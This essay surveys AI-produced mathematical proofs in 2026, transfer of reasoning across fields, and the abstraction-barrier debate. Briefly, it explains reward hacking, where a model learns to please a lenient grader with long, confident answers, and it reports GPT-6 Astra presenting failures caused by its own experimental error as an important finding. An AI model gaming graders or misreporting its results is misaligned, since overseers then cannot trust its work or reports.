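An OpenAI model called Astra then solved ten major problems, listed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One concerned games for two players who share entangled quantum particles. Astra proved that if they play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on this question as a graduate student, which led to some of the work he is proudest of. Yuen knew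 the subject thoroughly, so lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain why he hadn't found the general theorem.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that this can happen when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid (Guillen, 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). A day earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result for the simpler Euler equations, which ignore friction. He had worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic.

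Speed and numbers contributed most clearly here, since this was the problem that OpenAI gave to its 10,000 agents. It is harder to say where the ideas came from. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes a debate over how much credit the people and the machines each deserved.

### How Tao's view changed

In his August essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) set aside the debate over what AI could do. He asked readers to assume that AI would soon handle a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and considered how mathematicians should respond.

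Tao cited the First Proof project as evidence of what AI could already do. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but had never put the solutions online. Four AI systems attempted the problems, and experts marked the answers. For seven, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The solutions weren't online, so the systems couldn't have looked them up. The organisers chose the problems beforehand and reported the failures. The test shows that by late May publicly available models could do much more than retrieve known answers, but it can't show that AI surpassed people, because people had already solved every problem.

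*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They agreed that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but objected that AI companies treated solutions as the goal, whereas mathematicians value a solution mainly as a sign of better understanding. In the spring, Tao had already called problems a "proxy" for progress. He still held that view in September, though he had changed his mind about what AI could solve.

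### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems. This figure is not directly comparable with Tao's 1% or 2%, because the problems were different and some of the results were partial.

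Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, not from a large team of agents. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot that thinks for longer.

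A model writing 100 tokens a second produces as many words in three hours as a person could speak in 90 hours. The amount of thinking could be much larger, because ChatGPT Pro may follow several lines of thought at once and the model also worked on problems it failed to solve. Allowing a factor of ten for each gives 9,000 hours, or about four and a half years of full-time work. Specialists had together spent far longer on many of the problems. A few results could have taken much more computation than the average, but speed alone doesn't seem enough to explain the typical one.

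Knowledge is harder to rule out. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) says that the papers contain some tremendous ideas, but also that they are very badly written, that a few are wrong, and that they don't properly credit earlier work. Without proper credits, readers can't easily tell which ideas were new.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists the results that most interested him. They differ greatly in how close people had been.

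| Question | What experts thought or knew | The model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Does randomness help computers that have very little memory? | Almost certainly not, but nobody could prove it | It doesn't |
| Can a certain kind of shallow quantum circuit tell whether the number of 1s in a string is odd? | Open since 1999, and several researchers were closing in | It can't |
| Can a quantum computer quickly perform any operation if it can consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers? | Most expected that it couldn't | It can |
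| How many steps does it take to multiply two n-by-n matrices? | About n^2.373 | About n^2.25 |

Where researchers were already close to an answer, the model may only have saved them time. That is less likely for the question about quantum operations, because few people would have been looking for a proof of something they thought was false. The improvement for matrices is modest, since doubling their size now multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. But the method differs completely from the one people had refined for decades.

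### A new code for unique games

One of the October manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs one of a fixed set of colours. Each link has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because one can try each colour at a single point and follow the rules from there.

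The conjecture concerns networks where no colouring obeys every rule. Some have a colouring that obeys 99% of the rules, while in others no colouring obeys even 1%. With enough colours, telling the two kinds apart is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that experts believe have no fast method. So for many practical problems, nobody can do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation.

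Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, which is a way of writing down a colour with so much repetition that a checker can detect cheating by reading only a few symbols. The "long code", for example, records a colour by answering every possible yes-or-no question about it. With ten colours, there are 1,024 such questions.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the manuscript used "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, instead of the long code or its shorter variant. So an expert who knew the standard codes had not thought of the one that worked, as one would expect if the proof came from better reasoning. But this was her first impression of a proof that no human had yet understood, and she suspected that a simpler proof using a more natural code might exist.

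People were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of OpenAI's proof began to reach experts in September, and that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) says that in January he expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years.

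Speed alone probably doesn't explain the model's success, even if Gasarch was right and people would have found a proof eventually. If this proof took anything like the average amount of computation, the model needed much less thinking than many specialists would have done in 10 or 20 years. Reaching the same result with less thinking is a sign of better reasoning, wider knowledge or both.

### An algorithm that people could rewrite

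Suppose an engineer wants to connect a thousand towns with as little cable as possible and knows how much cable each possible link would need. The solution is called a *minimum spanning tree*. Any method has to check every link, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of links. A method that uses random choices had already achieved running time proportional to the number of links. The best method without random choices took longer by a factor that stays below five for any network that could exist.

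In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that reaches the minimum without random choices. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that finding one had been a major open problem for decades, and that Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified and then simplified the argument.

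The new method makes little practical difference, but it is unusually useful as evidence. Three people have worked through the argument and rewritten it, so other specialists can find the steps they had missed themselves and judge whether those steps came from the literature.

### The permanent and the determinant

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 20 million.

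Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no shortcut that is nearly as good. More precisely, the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than n², n¹⁰ or any other fixed power of the table's size n. Anthropic's proof gives this lower limit, leaving out a constant in the exponent:

steps needed ≥ n^((log n)^(1/3))

The exponent keeps growing with n, so it eventually passes any fixed number. OpenAI's limit is slightly weaker, with a power of 1/4 instead of 1/3. Both limits are far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method, so the true difficulty of computing the permanent is still unknown.

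Both proofs first compress a calculation in a highly non-obvious way and then use diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor introduced this method in the nineteenth century. It starts with a list of objects and constructs a new one that differs from the first in one place, from the second in another, and so on, so the new object can't be on the list. Every specialist knows the method. Many had put their hopes in a far more elaborate programme based on geometry and symmetry, which neither proof uses.

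So people probably did not fail for lack of a technique, at least in the final step. The compression may draw on less familiar work, and Aaronson said he understood little of it so far. The two companies' proofs look similar to him. If the models found them independently, finding the idea can't have been extremely lucky. But OpenAI released its proof a few hours after Anthropic, and it is unclear how independent the work was.

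AI systems have also disproved things that specialists believed. Aaronson mentions that both companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which made him slightly less confident that P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in his field. His confidence had fallen from 97% to 95% before the proof of Valiant's conjecture.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards:

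error of the estimate < √x × ln x ÷ 8π

For x equal to one trillion, the estimate can be wrong by at most 1.1 million, out of nearly 38 billion primes.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

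The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in 1969 for a related problem about equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero that repeats m times, there are at most D ÷ m solutions. Mathematicians normally use derivatives to find repeated zeros, but whole numbers have nothing that works quite like a derivative.

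Alpöge says that he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to a more realistic situation that resembled that setting. He had also recognised a version of Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in an argument that OpenAI had published. These ideas led him and Claude to try chains of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would take the place of one repetition of a zero.

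Claude then proposed that the chain should have √X lifts to count primes up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is one million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", although he added that in hindsight the length could hardly have been anything else. He says Claude amazed him in this way tens of times. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which commentators first took for a mistake.

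By this account, Alpöge set the direction, while Claude supplied several surprising steps and most of the technical skill. Part of Claude's contribution was knowledge, since Alpöge writes that he has little mastery of the advanced symmetric functions the proof uses. Speed helped too, as the project's timeline begins on 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement. But this account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. Alpöge also says that he doesn't yet understand some parts and is paraphrasing Claude's summary of them.

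In the spring, Tao had been fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. He also thought it would more likely come from people working with very powerful AI tools than from AI alone. Alpöge's account fits both expectations.

### How long is the proof, and has anyone else found one?

The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four separate computer checks of the whole proof found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A version of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that too.

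The new version is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so most of the original text was evidently unnecessary, and the proof is less likely to be mainly an enormous list of cases. The best-known proof of that kind, for the four-colour theorem about colouring maps, relied on a computer to check far more cases than people could.

People have begun to study the argument. Rubinstein used several AI systems to help write a 265-page guide, but it still depends on thirteen statements it doesn't fully prove. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

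A separate proof by a person would allow a rare direct comparison with Claude's reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo is working on a different argument in a 940-page manuscript, which Masullo says is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he completes it without relying on the AI proof, it will show that a person could reach the same result at about the same time, which would weaken the case that Claude reasoned better than people can. The unfinished manuscript doesn't show that, because many attempts to prove the hypothesis have failed since 1859.

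### Does a proof count if nobody understands it?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that standard, 17 million lines of code are not a proof. Tao is nearly as strict in his August essay. He would treat a proof as incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if a computer had verified it. Alpöge partly agrees, in that he released only the Lean code because a written version would have been unreadable. The one he generated for his own amusement ran to more than 250,000 pages.

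The objection is about what mathematicians should value, and it doesn't settle whether the system reasoned well. A system could find a brilliant argument and explain it terribly. Training may encourage this, because rewarding correct proofs and giving nothing extra for clear ones does little to make a model good at explaining. Klowden and Tao warn that an AI trained only to be formally correct could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every test but don't convey why the argument works.

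Unreadable proofs make it harder to tell whether better reasoning, speed or knowledge produced them. A brilliant idea and a long mechanical search can both lead to a proof that nobody understands. Until experts find the decisive steps, the evidence for better reasoning is indirect, such as how many years people spent on the problem and how much computation the system used.

Tao was optimistic about this in the spring. Once a proof exists in Lean, he said, people can study each step separately, remove parts to see what still works, and have other AI systems look for a more elegant version. This has started to happen. Gasarch reports that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the unique games proof and got one. But Tao's essay warns that a polished text can hide which steps are hard. Human authors tend to write more carefully about the steps they struggled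 with, which shows readers where to slow down.

### Chosen problems and unknown costs

Companies announce their successes more readily than their failures. According to Mowshowitz, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged after Astra's ten results in August that the company had tried other major problems without success. In October, the model failed to make publishable progress on roughly nine problems out of ten. The solved problems may therefore be ones that happened to suit AI.

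The release also affected some fields more than others. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who studies probability, as saying that the problems OpenAI said it had solved included every major open problem he had publicly mentioned in his career. He had named those problems long before, so OpenAI can't have picked them to flatter its model. But Calegari was looking for the fields that the release had affected most. In Calegari's own area, it had barely touched the central problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that connect number theory with symmetry.

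Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis answers the worry about selection. For decades, people had named it as the problem whose solution would show that AI had become dangerously capable. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. The argument is good because the problem wasn't chosen afterwards for being easy. But one success can't show how often AI would succeed on problems that hard.

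Low success rates are also weak evidence about whether AI reasons better than people, who had not solved any of these problems. They are more useful for judging how much of the success came from the number of attempts. If a company had 10,000 agents attempt each of 100 famous problems and solved one, the result would look very different from a solution on the first try. Tao complains in his essay that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the cost. OpenAI published averages for October, but no comparable figure for the Riemann hypothesis seems to be public.

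### Solving problems and building theories

AI systems solved problems that Khot, Valiant, Riemann and Erdős had posed using concepts developed by people. Besides solving problems, mathematicians create concepts, decide which questions are worth asking, and organise the answers into theories. Tao's essay treats building theories as at least as important as solving problems, but the October papers offer much less evidence about it. Calegari argues that solving every problem in the Langlands program would not finish number theory, any more than the periodic table finished chemistry. Famous problems mark the limits of present understanding, and solving them should lead to new questions.

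Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask. Quanta Magazine reported in April that algorithms had in some cases formulated a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with little human help. But producing true statements is much easier than finding ones that mathematicians will want to use.

The line between the two activities isn't sharp, because a hard problem may require a new concept. The code in the unique games proof is one candidate, and very long chains of theta lifts may be another. Patel asked Tao how anyone would notice an important concept inside a Lean file. Descartes' idea of describing points by coordinates joined algebra to geometry, but in Lean it would look like any other line. Tao replied that people can examine which steps a proof really depends on. He also said that an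 idea's value depends partly on what others later do with it, which can take decades to become clear. The code in the unique games proof would look much more like a lasting concept if mathematicians used it on unrelated problems.

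## Does better reasoning carry over to problems whose answers are hard to check?

Better reasoning in mathematics and programming partly carries over to other fields. Small models trained on problems with checkable answers often improve at other kinds of reasoning, though researchers can't always tell why. By late 2026, the leading models could master unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, but they did worse than competent employees on long professional assignments, which depend more on judgement. Nobody has yet properly tested whether a system trained on human ideas can form fundamentally new ones.

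### What can replace an exact check?

Reinforcement learning needs a score that separates good attempts from bad ones. A program can't grade a legal opinion or a business plan the way it can check a proof, so developers use substitutes for that check.

The most common substitute is a *grader*, a second language model that reads each answer and scores it. A grader doesn't have to be perfect. If it accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, good answers score higher on average, and training makes them more common. But the grader might accept 95% of the bad answers that are long, confident and full of references. Those would score higher on average than good answers, so with enough training the model will learn to produce them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it becomes a bigger problem as models get better at finding whatever scores highly.

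Written scoring rules, or *rubrics*, give the grader narrower questions. For the medical test HealthBench, OpenAI had 262 physicians write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. One criterion might be whether the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model using rubric scores as the reward. It scored up to 28% higher on HealthBench than a model rewarded with a single overall mark for each answer. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of, so an answer gets no extra credit for an insight that no physician anticipated.

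An accurate simulation can supply the score for tasks such as controlling a robot. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says progress might stall if AI became extremely good at everything people put into training environments but a gap remained between those environments and reality. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some abilities that carry over.

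Real outcomes are the most trustworthy check, but they are slow to arrive and depend partly on luck. If good business plans succeed 60% of the time and mediocre ones 50%, telling them apart reliably takes nearly 400 trials of each. A model can attempt 400 programming problems in minutes, but trying 400 business plans would take years.

Cindy Wu objected to Patel that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple programming problems, and that these models are now useful in many other fields. If abilities carry over this well, developers don't need an exact check for every field.

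### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

In 2025, Maggie Huan, Xiang Yue and colleagues compared more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved in mathematics had improved little elsewhere. The researchers then trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same kind of mathematics problems. The copy that imitated worked solutions got better at mathematics but lost some of its general ability. The other copy learned from its own attempts by reinforcement learning, and it also improved in other fields. A likely reason is that imitation pushes a model towards someone else's way of writing throughout, while reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does and leaves more of its other abilities intact.

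How well reasoning carries over depends on the field as well as the training method. In 2025, Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems from six fields and used them to train models with reinforcement learning. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on problems from other fields. They improved much less at logic puzzles, predicting the results of simulated processes and reading tables unless they trained on those tasks. Pretraining data contains far more text about the first three fields, so training on other fields may have been enough to bring out abilities the models already had.

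Reasoning skills sometimes seem to transfer between surprisingly different tasks. Bo Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by having it play Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against itself. It saw no mathematics problems during this training, but its mathematics results improved by 8.6%. Poker might teach a model to work through cases and weigh probabilities, which would also help with mathematics.

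Some of the apparent transfer may be peculiar to Alibaba's Qwen family of models, which includes the 14-billion-parameter model and those used in the poker and six-field experiments. Also in 2025, Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model at random. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. The random rewards taught it nothing about mathematics, so they must have made it use a helpful habit more often, such as writing out its reasoning as computer code. Random rewards did little for models from other families.

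Progress is uneven among the leading models too, and a lead in one field doesn't guarantee a lead in another, even when programs can check the answers in both. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The companies trained the two models on different material, so the comparison can't show how much either model's mathematics training helped with software.

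### Games without instructions

One way to test general reasoning is to give a system a task it can't have practised. ARC-AGI-3, from an organisation that François Chollet co-founded, is a set of small games played on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets a few controls but no instructions, and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can complete all the games.

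In July 2026, the best score ARC Prize listed for ARC-AGI-3 was about 30%, and OpenAI's best model had scored under 8%. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November. Some of this jump came from how the model remembered its work. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from better memory rather than better reasoning.

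The number of moves is more informative than the score. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Faster thinking can't explain this, because it doesn't reduce the number of moves. More thinking between moves could, just as a person might do better by studying the grid for an hour before every move. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles, so the result puts Astra above a typical person but doesn't show how it compares with an expert.

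Astra also made up its own shorthand for the games, with notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving coloured mechanisms. The shorthand expressed familiar ideas, such as length and position.

A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that a model has found the intended idea. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined an earlier kind of puzzle, in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a change and must apply the same change to a new grid. Given the grids as text, some models matched or exceeded human accuracy. But when asked for the rule, the models gave the intended one less often than people did, and often relied on a coincidence in the examples. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests for this by having models apply the same rule to several new grids. Even the best of the models it tested had trouble getting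 every grid in a task right, though it didn't test the leading commercial models.

Human experts still do better than AI models at longer games. In Slay the Spire, a player builds up a deck of cards over a long series of battles, and a poor early choice can lose the game much later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

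### Work that takes judgement

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its employees' work. The test has 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Newer models hadn't closed the gap by November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees.

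The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. It had the knowledge to run the experiment and plenty of time to think, but it didn't first check whether its own error had caused the strange result, as a good researcher would have. R&D World describes similar problems with agents that had six days and $3,000 each to do research. They could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers.

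Other tests of professional work give very different results. OpenAI's GDPval covers ordinary office work, such as preparing a sales forecast or a care plan. Experts compare the AI's work with that of other experts without knowing which is which. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 had already reached the experts' level. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs. When it came out in October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

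| Task | Leading AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | About half as many moves | Typical member of the public |
| GDPval | Roughly equal | Experts in each occupation |
| Slay the Spire, hardest difficulty | Wins 20% of games | Top players win about 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2, hardest difficulty | Wins 35% of games | Top players win about 95% |
| Epoch AI's own work | Meets 65% of requirements | Employees have to meet all of them |
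| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% of projects acceptable | Professionals completed every project |

Models do best when the instructions contain everything they need and success is clearly defined, and worse when they have to decide what matters or keep many parts of a project consistent. In the discussion with Patel, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, says that the areas where models have worse judgement or can't check their own work hold back everything else they do.

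These failures may have causes besides weak reasoning. Employees learn an organisation's standards over months, while a model with fixed weights starts afresh on each task. Some freelance projects require software that models still operate badly. Epoch AI also removed tasks from its test once Fable 5.1 could usually do them, so the remaining tasks are harder than the organisation's work as a whole.

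Low scores on very hard tests need careful interpretation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports how models did on 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 19.3%, while the best model at the start of November scored 12%. The low score doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than people, since no one person could do well in all those fields. Some models also lost marks because their safety systems stopped them from attempting certain tasks.

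### Results from the laboratory

Laboratory science combines reasoning that is hard to check with results that a measurement can settle. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues asked virologists and AI models what had gone wrong in practical laboratory work. The virologists got 22% of the questions right, even though the questions were in their own areas and they could use the internet. OpenAI's o3 got 44% right. A model can therefore outperform specialists at diagnosing problems from a description, including problems that require some practical knowledge people seldom write down. The test didn't measure the separate skill of carrying out the work.

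Protein design provides a more direct test, because a laboratory can make a new protein and see whether it attaches to its target. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2, or about 11%, attached to their targets. In 2023, RFdiffusion, a program that the biochemist David Baker's laboratory built for designing proteins, had a success rate of about 19%. The targets and definitions of success were different, so it is unclear which is better. But a general language model that can design working proteins at all must have learned something about their structure. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a useful drug.

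### The abstraction barrier

All of these tasks use concepts that people already had. The *abstraction barrier* is the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues credit it to Alexander Lerchner, a member of their group at Google DeepMind. They suggest that if the barrier exists, superhuman results might come "solely from superhuman speed and memory". An AI system could then have every advantage except better reasoning, and those advantages might still be enough for superintelligence.

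Lerchner argues that a program can't be identical to the machine running it, because the same program can run on a silicon chip or on a machine made of gears. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends the argument, says that a computation is what such machines have in common, and that someone has to decide which differences between them to ignore. In a chip, for example, a voltage counts as a 1 only because engineers decided that every voltage in a certain range would. On this view, turning the physical world into symbols takes a "mapmaker" who experiences that world, and a computer can only rearrange the symbols it receives.

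The argument is more relevant to consciousness than to discovery. Suppose a network sorts tumours into two types that no doctor had distinguished, and the types predict which patients will recover. The distinction is new and useful whether or not the network experiences anything. To establish the barrier, Lerchner would need to show that experience is necessary for finding such distinctions, as well as for understanding what they mean.

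Even small networks can form ideas that nobody gave them. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 2 makes 1. Its training examples contained only sums and answers, but it had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles using trigonometry. AlphaZero also developed ideas about chess that were new to grandmasters. A defender of the barrier could reply that people supplied the numbers and the rules of chess, and that finding patterns in symbols is easier than deciding what the symbols should stand for.

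*Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026), by contrast, presents experimental evidence for the barrier. Networks trained to classify specially constructed images were highly accurate when the images were small, but above a certain size their accuracy fell abruptly to 50%, no better than guessing. This is weak evidence for the barrier, because networks also struggle to learn some simple rules that involve no unfamiliar concept, such as whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. With such rules, the training procedure gets almost no information about which way to adjust the network.

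It is also hard to say what makes a concept fundamentally new. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), drawing on Immanuel Kant, suggests that a new concept makes previously unavailable thoughts possible, and so does more than summarise known patterns. Genewein and colleagues use a similar distinction, taken from the philosopher Margaret Boden, between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field and creating a new one. They place AI's achievements so far mainly in the first two groups. Some of the constructions in the proofs of 2026 might belong in the third.

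### Could a model have discovered relativity?

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a modern language model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Isaac Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and electromagnetism.

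No person of that time could have done it either. More than two centuries separate Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's, and in between thousands of people ran experiments, built instruments and taught each other what they found. A model with fixed weights and no laboratory can't do most of this. A fairer comparison would give many copies of the model a long time, a way to run experiments and a way to keep what they learned. If they still failed, the barrier would be much more plausible.

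Demis Hassabis has proposed a more demanding comparison with one person. He asks whether an AI system with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. Einstein worked on the theory for about eight years, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, so the test doesn't require centuries of work or a whole society.

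Researchers have begun to train models on old text alone. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text published before 1931. They showed it a few computer programs, which didn't exist before 1931, and asked it to write others. It solved only a few simple problems, mostly with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a program that encoded messages by shifting each letter forwards, it wrote the decoder by replacing a plus sign with a minus. That takes some understanding of the program, but it is far from inventing a new concept.

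Michael Hla tried something closer to Hassabis's test, with a smaller model and text from before 1900. When Hla described the results of famous experiments, the model sometimes suggested that light consists of definite quantities of energy, one of the first ideas of quantum theory. But Hla considered the model too small for meaningful reasoning. Someone who knows the right theory also gives part of it away by choosing which experiments to describe.

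These experiments can't yet show whether a model fails because it lacks an ability or because it was trained on too little text. Talkie was trained on about 260 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, and a model trained on that little modern text would also reason badly. Adding newer text would spoil the test, and even old collections often contain modern introductions or misdated documents. The talkie team found that an earlier version contained information about events after its cut-off.

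A successful theory would also be difficult to recognise. The planet Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and by Einstein's time astronomers knew that it did so by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. General relativity gives an extra rotation for each orbit of:

extra rotation = 6πGM ÷ (c² × a × (1 − e²))

G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. The result is about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives the missing 43 arcseconds.

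An automatic check could reward a model for any theory that produced this number. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of distance. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the power from 2 to 2.00000016, which gives the right number for Mercury but explains nothing else and turned out to conflict with the motion of the moon. A model trained to match the number would probably find Hall's easier answer long before Einstein's. To prefer Einstein's, a grader would have to value a theory that follows from a few general principles, or wait for new evidence such as the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919.

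### Grading a system that is better than its examiners

If AI does exceed the best people at something, ordinary tests will fail to show it. Suppose examiners write the official answers to a set of difficult yes-or-no questions and are right a fraction g of the time. If a system is right a fraction s of the time and its errors are unrelated to theirs, its score will be:

score = s × g + (1 − s) × (1 − g)

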